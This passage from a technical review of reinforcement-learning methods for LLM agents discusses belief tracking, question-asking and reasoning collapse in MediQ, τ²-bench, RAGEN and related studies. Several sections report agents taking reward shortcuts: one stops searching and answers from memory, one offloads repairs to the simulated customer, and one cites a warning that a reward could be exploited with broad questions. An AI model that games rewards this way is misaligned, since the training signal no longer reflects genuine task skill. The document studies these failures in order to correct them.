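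One task is a variant of the film-preference task used to test T3. The agent picks two films and two or three attributes, and a simulated user compares the films on those attributes alone. The question counts as informative if each film is better on at least one attribute, because every user would give the same answer if one film were better on all of them. The measure of belief tracking is how much closer the agent's estimate of the user's weights moves to the true weights.

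In the medical task, MediQ, the agent reads a description of a patient and chooses among four answers to a medical question. It can first question the patient, who is simulated by another language model. Action selection is measured by the number of new clinical facts each question brings out. Belief tracking is measured by how much the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer grows.

Rewards rose during ordinary training on MediQ and the two-attribute preference task, but belief tracking improved only a little and action selection stayed flat or got worse. In the three-attribute version, the measure of informative questions averaged 0.049 after training, or about one question in 20. If the films' scores were independent, random questions would be informative three-quarters of the time, because one of the two films would win on all three attributes with probability 1/4. The trained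 model may have fallen so far short because it chose pairs in which one film won on every attribute, or because many of its questions were repeated or invalid.

### Taking the patient's answers away

To test how much the conversation mattered in MediQ, Zou and colleagues replaced every patient answer with "Unknown" and left everything else unchanged.

| Model | Score with real answers | Score with only "Unknown" | Drop |
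|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Training raised the score by 19.75 points when the patient answered questions and by 25 points when the patient revealed nothing. Better use of the opening description could therefore explain the whole improvement. Belief consistency, a measure of how closely the agent sticks to its initial judgement, rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

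Part of this change may be an improvement. The untrained model may have changed its diagnosis after an "Unknown" without reason, and training may have corrected that mistake. The drop would then shrink even if the model paid just as much attention to real answers. High consistency is also appropriate when the replies contain nothing new. The scores differ from the main results (39.00 before training and 50.50 after ordinary PPO), so they probably come from different runs or settings. Still, the agent scores 55.50 without any answers and 61.00 with them, so it gains little from its questions.

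*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in a system whose searcher was trained only on rewards for final answers. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without any search rose from 0.5% to 100%. Accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, but the share of runs that produced a final answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%. While the system was still searching, about half of its answers were right, but it often failed to finish. Answering from memory may have become a dependable way to finish.

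Asking less can also be an improvement. In one example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), the agent pays to inspect options before choosing one. The untrained model inspected all 14 at a cost of 134 and finished with a net value of −40.71. After reinforcement learning, the model stopped after eight inspections costing 27, chose the same option and finished with 66.29. In another example, the trained model inspected all eight items before acting, while the untrained one committed too early. These are selected transcripts, but they show that reinforcement learning can teach a model both to investigate and to stop.

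### The same questions with a better reader

Informative questions might have gone unrewarded in the preference task and MediQ because they were not useful. To check this, Zou and colleagues kept each sequence of questions and answers fixed and compared the trained agent's belief updates with those made by a hand-written rule or a stronger reasoning model.

Informative questions correlated weakly with the final reward when the agent's own updates were used, and much more strongly when better updates replaced them. Since the questions and answers were identical, the difference must come from how the updater used them. The agent was collecting somewhat useful evidence but failing to use it well.

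This supports one half of the explanation, that poor belief tracking hides the value of good questions. But the questions stayed fixed, so it does not show that a model with a better updater would learn to ask more good ones. The evidence for the other half, that poor questions limit belief tracking, is less direct. It comes mainly from the "Unknown" test and the later finding that rewarding better questions also improved belief updates.

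### How fast can each skill grow?

The formal argument uses two measures. Let pₜ be the probability that the model's belief gives to the true state after t turns, and let p̄ₜ be the same probability for an ideal reasoner that applies Bayes' rule. For an attempt with H turns, the measures are

I = E[ p̄_H − p̄₀ ]

C = E[ Σₜ max(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, 0) ].

I measures action selection as the amount an ideal reasoner would learn if the model chose its actions. In the two-digit code game, the ideal reasoner starts by giving the true code a probability of 1/12. A first guess of 12 has five possible replies and raises that probability to 5/12 on average. If the model keeps repeating 12, the reasoner learns nothing more, so I is 5/12 − 1/12 = 4/12, or 0.33. The best strategy always identifies the code from the first two replies, so I is 1 − 1/12 = 11/12, or 0.92.

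C measures belief tracking by adding up every rise in the model's confidence in the truth and ignoring every fall. If that confidence goes from 0.2 to 0.4, back to 0.2 and up to 0.4 again, C is 0.4 although the net gain is 0.2. C also depends on the questions the model asks, because even a perfect reasoner would have a low C if it received only useless replies. Part of the dependence between the two skills is therefore built into the definition.

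The theorem covers models for which both I and C are small. For one training update of size η, it limits their growth to

increase in I ≤ η × α × C

increase in C ≤ η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C),

plus terms that become negligible when η is small. The constants α, β₁ and β₂ depend on the task and the model. If C is near zero, the first line leaves almost no room for the questions to improve. Belief tracking has somewhat more room, since the model can learn to make better use of the evidence it already gets.

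The proof assumes that:

- the hidden state stays the same during an attempt, and each action has only one possible reply in each state;
- the expected reward depends only on the final belief in the truth, never falls as that belief rises and has no sudden jumps;
- harmful changes in belief do not depend, on average, on which action the model took;
- the average gain from any single step is at most a constant times C;
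- the information still available from any belief the model can reach is at most a constant times I;
- a small difference in belief now leads to at most a proportionally small difference later;
- the gradients have an upper limit, and small updates change both measures smoothly.

Several of these assumptions nearly amount to assuming that a weak model has little to gain from any single action. By the theorem, the larger of the two measures can then grow by a factor of at most about 1 + ηm per update, where m is the larger of α and β₁ + β₂. Suppose ηm is 0.01, and both measures start at 0.01 and must reach 0.1 for the model to escape. Escape then takes at least ln(10) ÷ 0.01, or about 230 updates. Nobody has measured these constants for a real model. The limit allows exponential growth, so the theorem implies a slow start but doesn't rule out escape.

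The theorem also concerns two hypothetical updates, one that changes only the choice of actions and one that changes only the beliefs. A language model uses the same weights for both, so practice at interpreting answers could also improve its questions, and the theorem does not limit that effect. The proof also replaces the average reward with the reward at the average final belief, which is valid only if reward is linear in belief. But in MediQ, the reward jumps from 0 to 1 when the right answer becomes the most probable one.

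The theorem also does not explain why rewards rise. The model's final belief in the truth cannot exceed its starting belief plus its total gains. Because the proof treats the starting belief as fixed, the expected reward can hardly rise while C stays small. The increase must come from something the theorem does not model, namely better guesses from the opening information, as in the simple formula with g.

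### Moving credit between steps

The remedy, AReW (for "advantage reweighting"), keeps the outcome reward but changes how training distributes credit within an attempt. A question gets a mark of +1 if it was informative, −1 if it was not, and 0 if the rule makes no judgement. Belief updates can get marks too. If an attempt has P positive marks and N negative ones, the new advantage of step t is

Aₜ + λuₜ, where uₜ = 1/P for a positive mark, −1/N for a negative mark and 0 otherwise.

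Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a medical agent asks five questions, two of them informative, and then gives the wrong diagnosis, so each question has an advantage of −0.2. Suppose also that λ is 0.6.

| Question | Mark | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about medicines and learns that the patient takes isoniazid | +1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Asks about medicines again | −1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
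| Asks about travel, which the patient cannot answer | −1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Asks about numbness and learns of a new symptom | +1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Asks about family history, which the patient cannot answer | −1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The advantages add up to −1.0 before and after the adjustment, so the attempt as a whole still counts as a failure, but training now makes the two good questions more likely. AReW makes no adjustment when all the marks in an attempt have the same sign. A model that never asks an informative question therefore gets no help with its questions until it asks a good one by chance.

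### Results on diagnosis and preferences

The table gives success rates in percent. For the preference tasks, success means the similarity between the estimated and true weights improved by more than 0.03 over the starting guess, which is a modest requirement. FloDial is a set of troubleshooting dialogues in which the agent must identify a fault.

| Task | Model | Untrained | PPO | With marks on questions | With marks on questions and updates |
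|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.00 | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 |
| Preferences, two attributes | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 18.00 | 27.33 | 49.00 | 54.67 |
| Preferences, three attributes | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.00 | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
| Preferences, three attributes | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12.33 | 11.00 | 73.00 | 77.67 |
| MediQ | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.00 | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
| MediQ | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 35.25 | 63.50 | 71.75 | 70.75 |
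| FloDial, easy | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.33 | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 |
| FloDial, easy | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.33 | 24.33 | 41.67 | 44.33 |
| FloDial, hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.33 | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 |
| FloDial, hard | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 17.33 | 31.00 | 42.00 | 49.00 |

Both versions of AReW beat ordinary PPO in every row. Qwen's largest gain, from 18.33% to 80.33%, depended mostly on marks for belief updates, since it reached only 32.00% with marks on its questions alone. LLaMA reached 73.00% with marks on its questions alone. Weaknesses in asking questions and updating beliefs evidently limited the two models to different degrees.

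The agent's behaviour changed as well as its scores. For Qwen on the three-attribute task, the measure of informative questions rose from 0.049 with ordinary PPO to 0.834 with the full method. This is not independent evidence, because AReW directly rewards those questions. When GPT-5 graded the questions against a separate rubric, the average grade rose from 0.177 to 0.669. Marking only the questions also improved belief tracking somewhat, as the theory of mutual dependence predicts.

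### What happens when the marks are wrong?

Zou and colleagues derive a simple prediction for noisy marks. If a is the share of correct marks, weighted by how much each step matters, the benefit of an update is proportional to 2a − 1. Perfect marks give the full benefit, marks that are 90% accurate give 80% of it, and random marks give none. The researchers tested this by flipping marks at random:

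| Share of marks flipped | Preferences, three attributes | FloDial, hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary PPO | 18.3 | 21.3 |

Zou and colleagues describe the decline as gradual, but the preference results are erratic. Flipping 10% of the marks halved the score, while flipping 20% lowered it much less. Even with completely random marks, the agent scored 12 points above ordinary PPO. Large variation between training runs is a likely reason, and it makes any single score in the table hard to interpret. In FloDial the decline was smaller and smoother, except when 40% of the marks were flipped.

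Another test used the same marks as additional rewards. With accurate marks, this method scored 73.67% on the three-attribute task and AReW scored 80.33%, so most of the improvement came from having the marks. How the marks were applied mattered more when some were wrong. With 20% of them flipped, the additional rewards scored 32.33% and AReW scored 65.00%.

Incorrect positive marks were especially harmful. When the researchers turned 30% of the negative marks into positive ones, the model trained on additional rewards ended up with 5.94 positive marks for every negative one but succeeded only 23.33% of the time. The model trained with AReW had a ratio of 1.58 and succeeded 30.67% of the time. Additional rewards let a model gain by collecting more positive marks, whereas AReW's adjustments within an attempt always add up to zero. However, if AReW's λ is too large, training improves quickly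 and then often collapses.

### Letting the customer do the repairs

The telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, is a more practical test. The agent has to resolve a customer's technical problem by talking with the customer and using software tools. Some repairs require the agent's tools, and the customer can carry out others. Zou and colleagues trained a 14B model, with GPT-4o playing the customer.

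Under ordinary PPO, the model increasingly guided the customer through repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, so the reward rose. Around step 60, most successes relied on repairs by the customer, and tasks that required the agent's own tools remained difficult. The model had found an easy way to make progress and was getting less practice with its own tools.

With AReW, the model kept using its own tools, and average reward reached 0.50 over the same 70 training steps, compared with 0.20 under ordinary PPO. Guiding a customer through a repair may be the best solution when it works, but the shortcut was harmful because it displaced a skill that other tasks needed. This problem is broader than a failure to ask questions, but both arise because early rewards reinforce whatever the model can already do.

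### Where do the marks come from?

Marks are cheap to produce in these tasks because the training program has information that the agent lacks.

| Task | A question or action gets +1 if | A belief update gets +1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Neither film is better on every chosen attribute | The estimate moves closer to the true weights |
| MediQ | The patient can answer and the question is not a repeat | After a useful answer, the belief moves at least as far as it would have after "Unknown" |
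| FloDial | The simulated user answers "yes" | After "yes" or "no", confidence in the true fault rises |
| Telecom, with the agent working alone | The attempt newly matches an action on the evaluator's list | No separate rule |

The preference rule for questions needs only the films' scores, but the rule for updates needs the user's true weights, which are the answer to the task. FloDial needs the true fault, and the version of the telecom test without a customer takes its positive marks from the benchmark's own list of expected actions. An ordinary outcome reward also depends on a known answer but uses it only once, at the end, while AReW can use it after every step. Some of AReW's advantage over PPO therefore comes from this extra information.

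MediQ's rule for useful answers does not need the diagnosis, but it measures only how far the belief moved, not whether it moved in the right direction. Its rule for questions gives the same score to questions about a decisive symptom and an irrelevant one. *ECHO* (2026) argues that credit should depend on what the agent already knows and on whether the answer could change what it does next. FloDial's rule is cruder still, because "yes" earns +1 and "no" earns 0, even though a "no" can rule out just as many faults.

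Other training methods also differ in whether they need access to the right answer or the hidden state. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards each question by how much the reply raises the model's own probability for the right answer, so training requires a known answer. One of the baselines in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a language-model judge that compares the agent's stated beliefs with a description of the hidden state. A reward based on how much a reply changes the agent's next action does not need a known answer, but *InfoPO* (2026) warns that a model could exploit such a reward by asking broad questions that get long replies with little relevant information.

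A company that trains an agent on past cases may have the correct answers, because it knows how each case ended. It often won't have them when the agent learns from new cases as they arrive. It could still penalize repeated questions and failed tool calls, which it can detect without the answers, but nobody has shown that these penalties alone would be enough.

### Making the belief explicit

Several other methods work on belief tracking directly by writing the belief down and having the model act on it. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to keep a short record of its progress. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a separate program to calculate the probabilities. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) presents the Estimate-Verify-Update method, in which the model compares what it expected with what it observed.

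| Method | Form of the belief | Does it train the model? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PABU | Written record of progress and selected observations | Yes, on successful attempts | 81.0% of AgentGym tasks solved, against 65.4% for the best earlier trained model |
| Belief-State Engine | Probabilities from an outside program | No | 95% success on a two-door problem, against 80% without it |
| Estimate-Verify-Update | Written description, revised after each observation | Optional | Average gain of 3.3 points with prompting and 10.4 with training |

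PABU's record lists the task, the current stage, the actions already tried at that stage, the available actions and any observations worth keeping. It contains no probabilities. The model reads this record instead of its full history. With PABU, the model needed an average of 9.5 steps per task, compared with 13.0 for AgentEvol, the training method introduced with AgentGym.

Most of PABU's benefit seems to come from its training examples. On ALFWorld, a 1B model trained on the full history and the original actions succeeded 48.5% of the time. Replacing unproductive actions with the next useful one raised this to 84.5%, and switching from the full history to PABU's record raised it to 90.0%. The replacements share a drawback with other lessons from hindsight, since a corrected example may go straight to an object that the agent had not yet found.

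Jiang and colleagues also collect no new attempts during training, so the model cannot discover a strategy that isn't in the examples. On Wordle, where the whole task is finding hidden information, the model won 40% of games, twice the rate of the best earlier trained model, but GPT-4-Turbo won 88%.

The Belief-State Engine applies Bayes' rule outside the language model and shows it only the resulting probabilities. This can matter in the two-door problem, where a tiger is behind one door and a sound correctly indicates which one 85% of the time. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the other, and −1 for listening again. If p is the probability that a door is safe, the average reward for opening it is 110p − 100. After one sound, p is 0.85 and the average is −6.5. Two sounds that agree raise p to about 0.97 and the average to +6.7, so listening again after the first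 sound is worthwhile.

Without the engine, GPT-4o opened a door after the first sound in every game, even when it kept its own written belief. With the engine, it listened 1.45 more times on average and won 38 of 40 games (95%) instead of 32 (80%). But in a separate run with the same settings, it won only 21 of 25 (84%). In a larger problem, where the agent attacks a simulated network with 64 possible states, Chattopadhayay and Halder found no clear difference in reward, though they ran only part of their planned tests because of the cost.

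The engine must also be given a description of how the environment works, including the probability of every observation. This is realistic for a game with known rules, but rarely for a conversation with a patient. The model's weights do not change, so these results don't show whether training alongside such an engine would teach the model to ask better questions.

Wang and colleagues study agents that fail to use what they have just seen. For example, an agent sees a knife on a table and then goes looking for a knife. They collected 100 such cases from trained agents in ALFWorld and measured the agents' beliefs by asking yes-or-no questions and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. The agents had no strong belief about the fact in question before acting, but they had a strong, wrong belief after acting and before seeing the result. Seeing the result moved that belief only slightly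 towards the truth, a pattern Wang and colleagues call belief inertia.

When researchers added a description of the true state to the agents' histories, the agents' beliefs became correct and their success rate rose markedly. This suggests that the agents could have acted well if they had understood their situation. However, the researchers had chosen these cases because the agents had ignored an observation, and the description may have contained more than that observation.

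The proposed remedy has the model write an estimate of what its last action did, check it against the observation, and then revise its belief. In the formula, the model already has the new observation when it writes the estimate, so the estimate is not strictly a prediction. The method still succeeded on 49.8% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 46.3% when the model was asked to reflect several times, and it used slightly fewer reasoning tokens.

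The average gain was about 14 points for models trained by imitation and about 9 for those trained by reinforcement learning. The second figure is more relevant to self-locking because those models still learned from outcome rewards, without scores for individual steps. Agents using the method also needed fewer turns, 18.2 per task instead of 20.4, and attempted fewer invalid actions. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the remaining actions were more informative.

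## Why does reasoning collapse into repeated phrases during training?

The Estimate-Verify-Update method depends on the model's reasoning responding to what the agent has just observed, but an outcome reward does not require this. In RAGEN, the 2025 study of training over many turns, Wang and colleagues found that models often improved at first, then wrote almost the same reasoning every time and lost much of what they had gained. They call this the echo trap, a collapse in which the model repeats reasoning patterns that earned rewards earlier.

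The examples come from Bandit, a task in which the model chooses once between two options, seeing only their names. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15. Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.25. Before training, the model linked Dragon with patience and Phoenix with speed in one response, and argued in another that Phoenix would probably give a higher reward. After 150 training steps, it wrote that it would choose Dragon and gave no reason.

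In the Bandit task, Dragon is the better option, so always choosing it is the best strategy as long as the task stays the same. Repetition matters more when the task changes. Wang and colleagues tested this with options named after occupations, training models on one pair and testing them on another. Models that wrote out their reasoning chose the better option 100% of the time, compared with 81% for models trained to answer directly. When the payoffs contradicted what the names suggested, they did so 68% and 56% of the time, respectively. Reasoning still helped in Bandit, even though its average length fell from 66 tokens to about 18 during training.

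### Warning signs

Wang and colleagues looked for measurements that change before the average reward falls. One is the standard deviation of rewards among attempts from the same start. Another is the size of the gradient. A spike in it means a small update can change the model drastically. The table gives the training steps at which these changes appeared with PPO.

| Environment | Variation in reward | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
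|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at 40 | Collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around 70 | Peaks at 120 | 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near 10 | Collapses near 10 | 110 |

Reward variation gave 50 steps of warning before collapse on Frozen Lake and none on Sokoban. Gradient spikes were of little use as a warning because recovery was unlikely once they occurred.

A drop in reward variation can also mean that the model is succeeding, because attempts that all succeed earn the same reward. On Frozen Lake, the drop came when performance was close to its best. In Bandit, the low point may reflect a period when the model preferred Phoenix, which always gives the same reward. This would fit Wang and colleagues' description of the agent learning the safe option first. Low variation therefore shows that the model can learn little more from comparing attempts, but not whether it is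 succeeding, failing or choosing the safe option.

Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is, fell steadily in healthy training and often rose quickly or moved erratically when reasoning collapsed.

### Reasoning that earns no reward

In Sokoban, the average reasoning shrank from 307.1 tokens to 104.6 after 100 steps and 89.5 after 200. To see whether the reasoning was useful, Wang and colleagues also trained a model to give its moves without any. Both models trained on ordinary Sokoban, with these success rates in percent:

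| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 21.48 | 20.73 |
| Sokoban drawn with new symbols | 18.75 | 26.17 |
| Larger Sokoban | 2.34 | 2.73 |
| Frozen Lake | 19.92 | 19.53 |

With 256 test puzzles in each environment, only the gap in the second row is hard to attribute to chance. In that row, the model without reasoning did better.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward does little to sustain good reasoning, since a plan that succeeds by luck receives the same reward as a sound one. In one successful Sokoban attempt, the model wrote that it needed to "push the target", but targets do not move. Training would still have reinforced that sentence along with the winning moves.

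This evidence comes from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning may have been too poor to help. Written reasoning could also help more in tasks where the agent has to combine clues from several turns, which Sokoban doesn't require.

### The stabilised method

StarPO-S is the team's modified version of StarPO, their training method for whole attempts. It makes three main changes:

- It trains only on the starting states whose attempts vary most in reward. By default it keeps 25% of them, which means two of the eight in each batch.
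- It removes the KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving away from its original probabilities.
- It lets the probability of a well-rewarded token rise by up to 28% before clipping stops the push, instead of 20%.

On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the starting states extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented collapse for the whole run. This filtering helped GRPO less. It also added little on WebShop, a simulated shop where rewards already varied widely between attempts.

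### Varied wording that ignores the input

Low entropy would reveal a model that always writes the same sentence. But a model can also choose among many stock phrases that have nothing to do with the situation. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse and use an identity from information theory to distinguish it from healthy variety:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is everything the model has in front of it just before it reasons, including earlier observations and actions. Z is the reasoning it then writes, without the action. The terms are:

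- H(Z), the entropy of the reasoning across all inputs, or how hard it is to predict without knowing the input;
- H(Z|X), the conditional entropy, or how hard the reasoning is to predict when the input is known;
- I(X;Z), the mutual information, or how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

The usual entropy measure tracks H(Z|X), so it can stay high while I(X;Z) falls to zero.

Suppose the first guess in the two-digit code game was 12, and the reply was equally likely to be "one right, none misplaced" or "none right, one misplaced". A model that reasons about the reply might write "13, 14, 32 and 42 are left" or "one digit is in place, so try 13" after the first reply, and two different sentences after the second. A collapsed model writes "let me think carefully" or "I should consider my options" after either reply. The table below gives the entropies in bits if each model picks at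 random between its two available sentences. The last two rows show models that always write the same sentence after a given reply.

| Reasoning | H(Z\|X) | I(X;Z) | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences for each reply, all specific to it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The same two stock sentences for both replies | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One specific sentence for each reply | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One stock sentence for both replies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

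The first two rows have the same conditional entropy, although the reasoning in the second doesn't refer to the code. The reasoning in the third row is less varied but perfectly usable. The repeated sentences in Bandit look most like the last row. But the mutual information I(X;Z) can't exceed the entropy of the input, so if the names and payoffs never change, it is zero however well the model reasons.

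Partial collapse also reduces the mutual information between the input and the reasoning. Wang and colleagues prove that if a share α of the reasoning comes from a template that doesn't depend on the input, this mutual information falls to at most 1 − α of its previous value.

### Matching reasoning to its source

Nobody can calculate I(X;Z) exactly for long texts, so RAGEN-2 estimates it with a retrieval test:

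1. Take a batch of inputs and the reasoning that the model wrote for each.
2. Use the same model to calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would be after every input in the batch.
3. Count a match when the reasoning is most probable after the input that actually produced it.

With 64 inputs, random guessing would match the reasoning to its input 1/64 of the time, or 1.56%. If the score falls to that level, the reasoning no longer identifies its input. A second measure takes the log-probability of the reasoning under the correct input and subtracts its log-probability under the average of all the inputs.

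In training without filtering, retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

A correlation of 0.39 is modest, and some of it may arise because the runs used different strengths of filtering, which can improve both success and mutual information. Some individual results also don't fit the correlation. In one set of Sokoban tests, a run without filtering reached 54% retrieval accuracy and 17% success. Filtering by response length gave 91% retrieval accuracy but only 16% success, while one form of reward filtering gave 36% retrieval accuracy and 45% success. Reasoning could score well on retrieval by copying details from the prompt, so a high score does not show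 that the reasoning is useful.

### Why similar rewards could cause collapse

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse as a contest between two parts of each update. The task gradient comes from differences in reward. The regularisation gradient comes from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus that encourages varied wording, and neither depends on reward. For a starting state x, they prove that

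size of task gradient ≤ C × √Var(R | x),

where Var(R | x) is the variance of rewards among attempts from x, and C depends on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights. If eight of 16 attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the square root is 0.5. It is 0.24 if only one attempt succeeds, and zero if none does. Regularisation continues regardless, so it makes up more of the update as the rewards become more alike.

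To test this, the researchers sorted starting states into six groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew from the lowest group to the highest, and the regularisation gradient hardly changed. In another experiment, they trained four models on Sokoban, each using a different quarter of the starting states:

| Starting states used | Sokoban solved, % | Mutual-information measure |
|---|---|---|
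| Highest reward variance | 21.1 | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7 | 0.81 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0 | 0.73 |

This is good evidence that models learn little from low-variance starts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the update.

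It is less clear that regularisation makes the reasoning generic. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, which still responded to the input. Wang and colleagues prove that a model kept close enough to the original must have similar mutual information. The entropy bonus is a more likely cause. If it raises H(Z|X) by 0.5 bits but H(Z) by only 0.2, mutual information falls by 0.3 bits.

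But in the team's own comparison, mutual information stayed stable in runs with entropy or KL regularisation, while it fell in the unfiltered baseline. The regularised runs rarely matched the high mutual information and success of runs with filtering. Still, their stability is hard to explain if regularisation is the main cause of the collapse. Random noise in the task gradient may matter more.

The inequality also applies to advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation. That division can give a trivial difference in reward as much weight as a win, as with the formatting penalty. In Sokoban, each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so two failed attempts can earn different rewards just because one was shorter.

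### What filtering achieved

The remedy in RAGEN-2 resembles the filter in StarPO-S, but the share of starting states it keeps varies. It ranks the states by reward variance and keeps the highest until they account for 90% of the total variance. In one Sokoban run, it kept an average of 3.2 out of eight starting states. Because fewer attempts entered the update, each training step took 26% to 41% less time.

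The table shows the highest success rate reached during training, in percent, without and with filtering. MetaMathQA consists of mathematics problems, and in Countdown the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO. All models are versions of Qwen2.5.

| Algorithm and model | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
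| PPO, 3B | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO, 3B | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO, 3B | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, 3B | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |
| PPO, 0.5B | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
| PPO, 7B | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |

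Filtering helped most on Sokoban, except with Dr. GRPO. The size of the gain is uncertain because other Sokoban runs in the paper, apparently with the same settings as the first row, rose from 15.6% to 23.6% and from 17% to 38%. DAPO already discards starts whose attempts all score the same, so the smaller gain from filtering there suggests that removing near-ties also helps.

On Frozen Lake, filtering lowered GRPO's score by 3 points in one comparison and 5 in another. Wang and colleagues attribute the 5-point loss to starting states that all had similar reward variance, so the filter discarded data without separating good from bad. In that comparison, the standard deviation of the variances was 0.33 times their mean. In two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, the ratio was above 1. A team could calculate this ratio from one batch before training, but three settings are too few to establish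 a reliable threshold.

Filtering also needs rewards that reflect what the agent did. In Frozen Lake, filtering's advantage lasted up to 50% randomness and disappeared between 80% and 100%, where much of the variation in reward came from luck.

### Which of these environments hide information?

Few of the test environments require an agent to investigate.

| Environment | Study | What the agent has to find out by acting | Reward |
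|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | RAGEN | Nothing within an attempt, since the payoffs are hidden but it chooses only once | The payout |
| Sokoban | Both | Nothing, the whole board is visible | Partial rewards and a cost per move |
| Frozen Lake | Both | Nothing, though moves can slip | 1 for reaching the goal |
| MetaMathQA | RAGEN-2 | Nothing | 1, halved with each retry |
| Countdown | RAGEN-2 | Nothing | 1, or 0.1 for a wrong result using the right numbers |
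| DeepCoder (programming) | RAGEN-2 | Nothing | Depends on the number of tests passed |
| SearchQA | RAGEN-2 | Facts in documents | Depends on correctness and efficient searching |
| WebShop | Both | Product details | Depends on how well the purchase matches |

The filtering gains in the previous table therefore all come from tasks that show the agent everything it needs. The two RAGEN-2 environments that hide information also give graded rewards, which make ties between attempts less likely. No RAGEN-2 environment both hides information and rewards only complete success, the combination in which filtering is riskiest.

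### Repetition while entropy rises

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) studied training in WebShop and the household simulator ALFWorld, which both hide information from the model. Entropy fell as models learned the required format, then rose sharply and fell again in a repeating cycle. During the rises, models repeated more sentences within a response and more often chose product attributes that were not on the page.

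Li and colleagues attribute this collapse to successful and failed attempts having similar internal representations in the model. Lowering the probability of a failed attempt therefore also lowers the probability of similar successful ones. If cⱼ measures how closely the gradient of attempt j matches those of the others in its group, and Aⱼ is its advantage, the group's average log-probability changes in proportion to Σⱼ Aⱼcⱼ. When the gradients of failed attempts match the rest most closely, the sum is negative and even successful attempts become less likely. The lost probability spreads to other responses, including poor ones. If a response full of repeated sentences still leads to success, training reinforces the repetition, which can persist after the entropy of the model's outputs falls.

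To remedy this collapse, SEAL trains the model's internal representations to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. With GRPO, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 81.0% to 83.8% on ALFWorld and from 77.0% to 80.1% on WebShop. A 1B Llama model that had collapsed to 0% on WebShop reached 79.7% with SEAL.

Both accounts may be right, because repeating a sentence within one response is a different problem from using the same reasoning for every input (template collapse). No single entropy reading identifies both problems, since repetition can increase while entropy rises, and template collapse can occur while entropy stays steady.

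### Does filtering discard the hardest tasks?

Early in training, an agent may fail every attempt at a task whose key information is hard to find. The reward variance is then zero, so the filter removes the task from that update. This loses no reward signal with GRPO, since every advantage was already zero. PPO can lose useful signal, however, because the critic's value estimate may rise after a useful question even if the attempt later fails.

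The filter could also discard a rare success, which is a bigger concern because that success may be the first evidence of how to solve a hard task. Suppose a batch has eight starting states with 16 attempts each, and rewards are 0 or 1. Four starts have eight successes each, one has a single success and three have none. The first four account for 94% of the total variance, so a 90% filter keeps them and drops the start with one success. Ordinary GRPO would have given that success an advantage of about +3.9.

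The filter only affects updates, so the agent can attempt the task again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration and that reward variance is a less reliable guide when rewards are sparse.

How soon another success comes depends on the number of steps the agent must get right. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, consider a task that requires H correct actions in a row, each with probability ε. If the policy does not change, the expected number of groups of K attempts before one contains a success is

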